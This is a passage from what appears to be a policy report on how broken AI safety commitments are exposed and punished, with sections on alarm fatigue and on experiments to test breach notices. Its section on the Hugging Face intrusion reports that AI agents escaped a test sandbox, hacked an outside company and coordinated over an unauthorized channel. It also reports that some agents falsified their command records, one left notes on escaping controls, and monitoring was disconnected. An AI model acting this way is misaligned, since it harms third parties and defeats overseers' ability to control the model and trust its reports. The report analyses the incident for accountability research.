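Fortune (2025) cited a promise Google had made at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report with every major release that was more powerful than existing models. A week later, Google published the model card while the model was still a "preview", although it had said it would wait until the production launch. The criticism may have hurried the company, or Google may have changed its plans for other reasons.

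The parliamentarians wrote four months after the missing report became news. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) called the release "a troubling breach of trust". It demanded that Google DeepMind treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and say for each release which governments and outside groups had tested the model, and when.

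PauseAI UK, a campaign group, got the signatures by having volunteers email their representatives. It also supplied a background document in which PauseAI set out Google's commitments and how Google had violated them. This was effectively a breach notice, and it gave legislators with no technical training something they could sign. The group counts 63 signatories, but only 14 of those it lists are among the 650 members of the House of Commons. The others are peers, bishops and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

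Google rejected the accusation, and a spokesperson said the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those it made in Seoul (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). But Google also gave TIME information that it had previously withheld. It named three outside testers (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and said that the UK AI Security Institute had received the model only after its release. For this one model, the disclosure partly met the third demand. It also made the accusation look stronger, because Google had committed in Seoul to test models before deploying them, with independent evaluators "as appropriate".

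No timetable or new definition of deployment has surfaced in response to the other two demands. Less than six months later, Google was involved in the dispute over whether it had run new evaluations for Deep Think.

Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group had picked Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London, and that it was worried about other companies too. The seriousness of the breach had little to do with the choice. The parliamentarians did not write to OpenAI or xAI. OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first model card. xAI had published no report for Grok 4 when the letter came out.

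The signatories also had no penalty to threaten, so a letter was about the strongest step available to them. Peter Kyle, later the British technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI.

### Customers, investors and staff after Anthropic's change of policy

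Anthropic dropped its pause pledge on Tuesday, 24 February 2026. That Saturday its chatbot, Claude, became the most downloaded app in Apple's US store.

Claude's popularity had been rising before then. It ranked 124th on 28 January, according to Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks app downloads. By the day after the policy change it was sixth, and a day later it was fourth, according to Market Realist, which used the same company's data. Anthropic told the broadcaster CNBC that its number of free users had grown by more than 60% since January and that its paid subscribers had more than doubled in 2026.

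Claude's jump to first place almost certainly had nothing to do with the pledge. That Friday, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract because it refused to loosen its limits on military use of Claude (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026). OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day. On Saturday, one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store grew by 775%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and some users called for a boycott.

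Within one week, Anthropic gave up one safety promise and refused to give up another, and consumers responded to the refusal. The new customers would have hidden any departures over the pause pledge. App rankings also don't measure how business customers responded, and no other measurement of their response is known.

The military dispute was much easier for users to act on than the pause pledge. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon and its main rival had accepted, so an angry user could delete one app and install the other. President Trump had also attacked Anthropic in public, which made the dispute national news. Someone angry about the pause pledge had to care about a danger that hadn't arrived, and had no obviously better company to switch to.

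The Pentagon, also a customer, reacted in the opposite way. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, puts the value of the contract at up to $200 million, and the department also blacklisted Anthropic. Anthropic therefore received the largest identifiable penalty that week, for keeping a restriction. Tools that make safety commitments easier to see will also show them to customers who want fewer of them.

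No investor is known to have responded to the February revision either. Anthropic's shares weren't publicly traded, so it had no daily share price that could have fallen. Its board had approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of TIME's report.

No staff resignation clearly tied to the revision has surfaced. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). His complaint fits a company that has given up a promise to pause, but it is broader than that and came more than six months after the revision.

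Employees did act together in July, but not to protest against their employers. More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed the statement. The Next Web quoted a signatory from Google DeepMind who doubted that companies could slow down on their own, asking "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" Kaplan had given a similar reason for dropping the pledge, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Employees who accept this argument have less reason to punish Anthropic for acting on it.

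### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyberattacks. Agents running on these models exploited a software flaw to get online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. OpenAI worked out that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026).

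METR later found that more than 1,200 agents meant to work independently had communicated through an unauthorized message board. It also found that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* adds that some agents falsified records of the commands they had run.

Officials reacted quickly:

- **3 August:** Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve its documents, protect whistleblowers and stop this kind of test until it could run one safely.
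- **24 August:** Alabama opened its own investigation into OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as Priest (2026), in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, announced.
- **9–10 September:** Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, launched an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked it to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about the risks of its models.
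- **September:** California announced a formal investigation. Its attorney general and a bipartisan group of his counterparts also urged Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers, according to the California Attorney General.
- **30 September:** An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, as CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports.

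California then issued a subpoena on 1 October and filed a lawsuit in November. The federal inquiry may not have resulted from OpenAI's disclosure of the intrusion, because Axios reported that the inquiry had begun earlier.

The intrusion reportedly fell outside SB 53's reporting rules, but OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks afterwards and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also began asking for stricter laws. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements, including independent assessments and incident reporting. On 3 August, 18 days before OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks. No fine or judgment against OpenAI over the intrusion has been reported.

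### What officials used as evidence

The attorneys general based their 3 August letter on press reports, Hugging Face's technical account and OpenAI's own statement. They wrote that "multiple red flags" had preceded the intrusion. In one case, an agent had left notes explaining how later agents could escape OpenAI's controls. In others, monitoring systems had been disconnected. The attorneys general took all these warnings from news stories. Their letter doesn't mention the AI Safety Index, the Midas Project's tracker, OpenAI's safety framework or any earlier promise that OpenAI had broken.

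The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection laws, which generally forbid companies to mislead the public. A safety promise that OpenAI had made and not kept would have supported that argument. They could have cited The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, or critics' suggestion in July that a model in use inside OpenAI had reached the Critical level of the company's Preparedness Framework.

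They may have left these complaints out because OpenAI disputed the first one, or because the case based on the hack was strong enough without them. They did tell OpenAI to preserve everything about its policies for safe testing and any earlier intrusions by its models, so the promises could still matter later. By November, California had filed a lawsuit that cites OpenAI's alleged failures to follow its own policies. It is unclear whether the state's lawyers learned of those alleged failures from a watchdog.

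Hawley did rely on an outside group, METR. He cited its assessment two weeks after it came out, including its findings about how the agents had coordinated. The researchers, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, had spent six days at OpenAI, and METR said it took no payment from the company. A tracker that works only from public documents doesn't have that kind of access. The assessment was also about an event Hawley already cared about, and it appeared while he could still use it.

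An independent record doesn't stop people from claiming more than it supports. Hawley wrote that there was evidence OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue, but METR hadn't determined when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. The attorneys general said the agents wanted to steal an answer key, but METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* even says that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, and lists Alaska instead of Arkansas among the states that signed. A rough understanding of what had happened was enough for these officials to act.

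### Visibility and harm

The intrusion was easy to see, but it also had a victim that went to the FBI, it looked like an ordinary crime, and OpenAI admitted that its models had done it. None of this is true of the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, where no outsider was hurt and the two sides disagree about what a sentence means. Any of these differences could explain why officials responded faster to the intrusion, so this is not enough to conclude that they punish AI companies whenever a failure is easy to see.

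The intrusion shows that punishment, the last step in enforcing a promise, can work. Within three weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, American officials had found legal powers they might use, even though no law had been written for the purpose. A lack of anyone able to act therefore doesn't explain the weak response to broken safety promises.

The reaction against ChatGPT suggests that people don't always wait for harm before they object. They left one-star reviews just after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal. But a public fight with the president brought that story far more attention than a breach notice would be likely to get, and people were objecting to what OpenAI had agreed to do, not to a broken promise.

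A better test would compare two failures that did similar harm but received different amounts of publicity. The reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Research come closest. Both were 22 days late and neither delay is known to have hurt anyone, but campaigners took up only Google's case, and only Google had to answer to parliamentarians. This suggests that an organized complaint can produce a response on its own, though a modest one. The comparison is imperfect, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was a more important release and the companies had different governments nearby.

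Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes by their own models within days of OpenAI disclosing the intrusion, according to The Next Web, but the attorneys general addressed their letter only to OpenAI. OpenAI's case was the first and involved a well-known victim, so they may have been responding to the scale of the event as much as to its publicity.

### Exposures and consequences

"None found" in this table means that no public response has come to light, so private ones may be missing.

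| Exposure | Audience | Response | Consequence for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Press | Stories mostly about grades | None found |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Companies | Meta answered the next survey and xAI did not | More disclosure by Meta, less by xAI (cause uncertain) |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Press | Some stories led with weakened pledges | None found |
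| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Anthropic | No response found to the advice to restore its pledge | None found |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing report, 2025 | Press | Reports that Google had broken its promises | Model card earlier than Google had said (cause uncertain) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's late report, 2025 | British parliamentarians | Letter with three demands | Google named three testers; no timetable found |
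| xAI's missed deadline, 2025 | Press | Critical coverage | Framework published three months late (cause uncertain) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, 2026 | California's attorney general | Would not confirm or deny an investigation | None found |
| Zhu's count of silent revisions, 2026 | All | None found | None found |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, 2026 | Customers | Downloads rose, most likely because of the Pentagon dispute | No loss visible (cause uncertain) |
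| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, 2026 | Investors | None found | None found |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, 2026 | Staff | No resignation clearly tied to it | None found |
| OpenAI's Pentagon deal, 2026 (not a breach) | Customers | Boycott calls and a surge in one-star reviews | ChatGPT fell behind Claude in Apple's US store |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | State attorneys general and senators | Letters, investigations, a subpoena and a lawsuit | Legal action, still unresolved; OpenAI also paused some training |

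## Keeping warnings from being ignored, and testing whether they work

If most notices of broken commitments turn out to be trivial or wrong, people may stop reading the ones that matter. Watchdogs could cause this by publishing more notices, which they may be tempted to do because most of those so far have had few consequences for AI developers.

### An argument about burglar alarms

Political scientists have argued about the same problem in news coverage. In *A New Standard of News Quality*, Zaller (2003) argued that most people won't put in the effort to form an opinion on every major issue, although many critics of journalism believed the news should tell them enough to do so. He borrowed the scholar Michael Schudson's comparison of citizens to parents watching their children at a swimming pool. The parents look idle, but they are ready to act if something goes wrong.

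Zaller thought that news for a mass audience should therefore work like a burglar alarm. It should be loud, dramatic and hard to miss, but go off only for problems that need attention, "and not too often". Journalists who report every potential problem will lose their audience. He took the idea from research on the US Congress, which seldom patrols government agencies for trouble and mostly waits for aggrieved citizens to complain. He also drew on the economist Anthony Downs, who argued that busy people can rely on groups that specialize in a subject, as long as they know which way each group leans. A watchdog that reads safety frameworks so that others don't have to is one such group.

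Bennett (2003) replied in *The Burglar Alarm That Just Keeps Ringing*, objecting that the news already sounded alarms all the time and that this drove people away. In the early 1990s, Americans saw more and more stories about savage crimes while the murder rate was falling. Politicians responded with sentencing laws that sent many people to prison, often for fairly minor offences.

Bennett also found that the proposal does not penalize false alarms, attach any consequence to an alarm that fails to ring, or specify who decides what is important. He thought thorough, unexciting reporting kept false alarms in check, so news organizations needed it as well as alarms.

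Neither scholar ran an experiment, but Bennett's three gaps are a useful checklist for a watchdog. A watchdog has less reason than a television station to compete for viewers, though it still needs attention to raise money.

### Alarm fatigue among doctors and nurses

Medicine has better data on how often people act on alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinics' software showed them more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of them.

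Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they got per visit, so a clinician who accepted 20% would accept about 14% with one more. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

Clinicians didn't seem to tire of a reminder just because it had been around for months. Of six new reminders that the researchers followed, only one drew a response that peaked early and then declined. It was about flu vaccination, and patients seen late in the season had probably already been vaccinated. This suggests that watchdogs can use the same format for years if they keep the number of notices down.

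The study was observational, so something else about the clinicians or their patients may explain part of the pattern. Clinicians are also often right to dismiss a reminder. But Baseman, Revere and colleagues (2013), in *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, found something similar with messages that are closer to breach notices. They sent public health bulletins to health professionals in King County, Washington, and telephoned 5 to 10 days later to ask what the bulletins had been about. Each extra message per week from the local health department cut the odds of remembering the bulletin by 41%. An even chance of remembering it would fall to about 37%.

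The true reduction could be from 13% to 61%, and the researchers didn't control how many other messages people received. One extra message a week was also a large increase, since the average participant got about one every five weeks from the department's mailing lists.

### What a reader should infer from the next notice

An invented example shows why weak notices harm strong ones. Suppose a watchdog checks 100 promises and companies have seriously broken five of them. The table compares four ways of deciding what to publish.

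| Policy | Serious breaches published | Mistaken notices | Trivial notices | Chance that a notice is serious | Serious breaches missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish only what the company admits or a court confirms | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 3 |
| Check carefully, then publish | 4 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 1 |
| Publish quickly | 4 | 5 | 0 | 44% | 1 |
| Publish quickly and include every small lapse | 4 | 5 | 11 | 20% | 1 |

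Suppose a journalist needs a day to look into a notice, and a serious breach is worth four days of her time. Looking into a notice makes sense if the chance that it is serious is above 25%. She will follow up notices from the watchdog that publishes quickly, but not from the one that also includes every small lapse. Even if all 11 extra notices are accurate, including them means she looks into none of the four serious cases.

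Publishing only confirmed breaches also works poorly, because the watchdog then stays silent about three of the five. The careful policy does best here, and it differs from the quick one only in avoiding four mistakes. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), an interview study of labels on AI-generated images, suggests that users' trust in labels is fragile once some prove wrong. A watchdog will therefore usually gain more from spending another week on a case than from publishing first.

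### Sending fewer and better notices

A watchdog needs to publish its threshold for announcing breaches before any case comes up. This answers Bennett's question about who decides what is important. The watchdog might announce a breach only if the promise concerned a safeguard, test or safety report for a model already in use, or if the company missed a deadline by more than 30 days. xAI's late framework would qualify. A yearly policy review held a week late would go into the register without an announcement.

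In *We don't live in a harm reduction world*, health workers faced the same choice with warnings about dangerous street drugs. They worried that important alerts would get lost among all their other messages, but they also wanted to share as much information as possible. Announcing only the broken AI safety commitments that pass a set threshold, while listing all of them in a register, would meet both needs.

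The watchdog should decide whether to issue a notice based on how serious the alleged breach is, not on whether anyone has confirmed it. If it waited for confirmation, it would say nothing about most of the important cases. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, would warrant a notice with the word "disputed" in the first line. Some of these notices will be mistaken, which is another reason to check each case carefully.

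A watchdog should announce each breach once, and again only if the status of the case changes, such as when the company admits the breach or puts it right. If the company sends a second reply or a critic adds a new argument, the watchdog can update the case page without another announcement. Several watchdogs may notice the same breach. To avoid sending journalists repeat emails about it, they could share case numbers and agree who will make the announcement.

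Readers also need to see which cases are closed. A list of 40 accusations looks alarming but isn't very informative. If it is labeled "3 open, 35 resolved, 2 withdrawn", readers can focus on the three open cases. The label also gives the company a reason to fix the problem, since its count of open cases will then fall.

A fixed publication day is harder to justify from the evidence. Baseman and colleagues sent their bulletins on different days of the week and had no data on which day worked best, and Zaller wanted alarms to go off at irregular intervals. The main advantage is that one monthly bulletin replaces several messages, and journalists know when to expect it. A watchdog could publish on the first Tuesday of each month and publish sooner only when waiting would be dangerous, for instance if a company were still selling a model without a promised safeguard against biological weapons.

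Different readers need different kinds of warnings. Zaller exempted news for specialists from his standard, and *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reports that staff grew tired of both alerts that didn't fit their role and missing information. One complained of needing six clicks to get a single answer. A regulator who received only a one-line alert would have a similar complaint.

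| Reader | Product | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | One or two sentences on what the company promised, what it did and whether it disputes this | Only for breaches above the threshold |
| Journalists and legislators' staff | A page listing new cases and changes of status | Once a month |
| Regulators and specialists | The full register, with the exact clauses, evidence and replies | Always available |

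If the full register lists every promise the watchdog has checked, including those that were kept, readers can also tell whether a company has no warnings because it kept its promises or because nobody checked.

### Testing whether people understand a notice

These rules come mostly from newsrooms and clinics, so a watchdog should test its notices on its own readers. A comprehension test is the cheapest place to start. The watchdog shows a notice to people with no technical training for a minute, takes it away and asks:

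- Which company made the promise?
- What did it promise?
- What happened instead?
- Does the company dispute this?
- Did the notice say that anybody was hurt?

The last question identifies people who read too much into the notice. A reasonable pass mark would be 80% of people answering each question correctly. With 250 people the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the watchdog would want at least 85% before relying on the notice.

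A test of whether people remember a notice should also include a question about something that was never in it. Baseman and colleagues asked about an invented topic, and 28% of the people who remembered the real topic when prompted also claimed to remember the invented one. Without this check, the researchers would have counted some people who tend to say yes as well informed.

Asking people which format they like best can't replace testing whether they understand it. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) tested seals of approval for AI systems and found that participants' preferred type of seal was the one they understood least.

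### What experiments on labels and promises have found

No published experiment appears to have tested how people react when a developer breaks its own safety framework. The closest experiments test seals of approval, promises a machine makes to its user, and warnings about a chatbot's behaviour.

In the most relevant study, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side. Some people saw no label. Others saw one of three banners, which said that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that it might do so and that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

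The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot and made people say they were less likely to use it again, by 0.15 standard deviations for the shorter warning and 0.11 for the longer one. But neither warning made people less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to make amends.

Breach notices could produce a similar gap if people think less of a developer but keep using its products as before. The comparison is limited because the warnings described how the chatbot might treat the user in that conversation, and a broken safety promise seldom affects the reader so directly.

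Research on seals is mixed. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302, and concluded that labels can effectively communicate whether an AI system is trustworthy. Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals generally made no difference, except to people who trusted the institution behind them. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites one earlier study in which seals raised trust in online shops and another in which AI certificates had no effect. A clear and correct notice might therefore achieve little if few people have heard of the watchdog that issued it.

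*AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on machines that apologize, describes an experiment involving a broken promise. Albayram and colleagues compared a system that said "I promise to do better next time" with one that said "I cannot do better than this". Users initially had more trust in the system that made the promise, but their trust fell substantially when it didn't improve. Those users saw the failure themselves, whereas the public has to hear about a broken safety commitment from somebody else.

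### A survey experiment on breach notices

To test the notices directly, a watchdog or university could randomly assign people to four groups. One group would read nothing about a breach. The other three would learn about the same real breach by a company, one from a technical description, one from a plain notice and one from a letter grade for keeping promises. Everyone would then say whether they intended to use the company's product in the next month.

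Suppose that half of the people who read nothing intend to use it, and that the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 45%. They need enough people to have an 80% chance of finding a fall of that size if it is real (80% power), while accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The number per group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

so four groups need about 6,240 people. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited only 700 per group because they were looking for effects of at least 0.15 standard deviations, which would be about 7.5 points here. The warnings in their study lowered intentions to return by the equivalent of roughly 5 to 8 points, so a target of 5 is sensible.

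The experiment needn't be expensive. At the $12 an hour that Ibrahim's team paid, a five-minute survey costs $1 per person, or $6,240 before the recruitment platform's fees. Costs rise quickly with more ambitious questions:

- **Testing each of the three formats against the group that read nothing.** Three comparisons give chance three opportunities to produce a false result. A standard correction raises the requirement to about 2,080 people per group.
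- **Finding out which format works best.** If one format lowers intended use to 45% and another to 47%, detecting the difference takes about 9,700 people per group.
- **Studying one company's main users.** In a survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants, Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, found that ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Gemini for 25%. Finding 1,560 people who mainly use Gemini means screening about 6,240 AI users for each group.

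Intentions are only a rough guide to behaviour, so researchers could use the design of *Safety Nudges* (2026), which recorded people's chatbot use, with their consent, for a week before and a week after it began showing them safety warnings. A study of breach notices should also track people who never see a notice, because chatbot use may change from week to week anyway.

A choice experiment could also measure how much cheaper a product has to be before people will accept it from a company with an open breach. Zou used this method to estimate that users would pay $11.20 a month to keep humans from reading their conversations. Zou also found that nearly everyone worried about privacy, but that whether they acted depended on what they knew, not on how worried they were. It would therefore be worth testing a version of the notice that tells readers how to act, for example by complaining to the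 attorney general or switching to another assistant.

The survey should also measure political reactions, since customers aren't the only audience. General questions about regulation won't help much, because people already tend to support it. In a seven-country experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that respondents preferred safety over innovation and government authority over private authority before anyone told them about a breach. It would be better to ask whether this company should be fined for this failure, then offer respondents the chance to send a message to their representative. The number of messages sent is stronger evidence of a political reaction than the number of people who approve of a fine.

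### Looking for a reaction in share prices

An event study checks whether investors punished a company. The researcher uses several months of prices from before the notice to estimate how the company's shares normally move with the market, then subtracts the expected movement from the actual one. This leaves the part specific to the company.

That remainder is noisy. If it typically varies by 1.5% a day, it varies by about 2.6% over three days (1.5% times the square root of three). A single company's shares must move about 5% more than expected (1.96 times 2.6%) before the move can be distinguished from chance.

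Few broken promises would justify such a fall. At its offer price in November 2026, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A 5% fall would have reduced that by about $55 billion, while California's fines are capped at $1 million per violation. An investor could take a broken promise seriously and still not sell enough to cause a visible drop.

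Averaging over many cases makes smaller effects visible. With ten unrelated breaches, an average move of 1.6% would stand out. A researcher would need about 53 breaches to have an 80% chance of detecting an average fall of 1%, and there have been far fewer clear cases so far.

Researchers also have to check whether the company is publicly traded. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA have been for years, but much of their value comes from other businesses. xAI is part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 and mostly does other things. OpenAI has postponed its share sale until 2027, according to WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record*.

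Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. By 4 December they had traded for at most 11 days, too few to show how much their price normally moves. On the first day they fell 13%, from $111.50 at the open to $97.17 at the close, and nobody has linked that fall to a safety promise. If the shares settled at a daily variation of 4%, a three-day move would have to exceed about 14% to stand out.

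Anthropic's share price may also fall over the coming months because early investors and staff, most of whom couldn't sell their shares at first, will become free to sell. Any study should compare Anthropic with other AI companies as well as the whole market, since news about one AI company can affect the share prices of them all.

### What the results would mean

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
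| Many people fail the comprehension test | The notice is unclear, so the test can't show whether people care |
| People who saw the notice use the product less in the following weeks than people who didn't, or send more messages to their representatives | Punishment, or at least an attempt at it |
| Intended use falls by 5 points but recorded use doesn't change | Disapproval without punishment |
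| People understand the notice and trust the company less, but intended and recorded use stay the same | Awareness only |
| People understand the notice in a test, but subscribers to the bulletin remember it no more often than an invented one | The signal is ignored |
| Shares fall by more than 5% compared with similar companies, with no other news | Probably punishment by investors |
| Shares move by less than 5% | Inconclusive for a single case |

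With 1,560 people per group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 3.5 percentage points. If the study finds that the notice made no difference to intended use, the researchers can rule out a fall of 5 points. If it finds a fall of 2 points, the true figure could be anything from a fall of 5.5 to a rise of 1.5, so they can't say whether the notice worked.

Before collecting data, the researchers should publish the smallest effect they will count as punishment, as Ibrahim and colleagues did for their outcomes. Otherwise, a watchdog that wants its notices to matter could describe a 2-point fall as a public backlash, and a developer could describe the same fall as proof that nobody cares.
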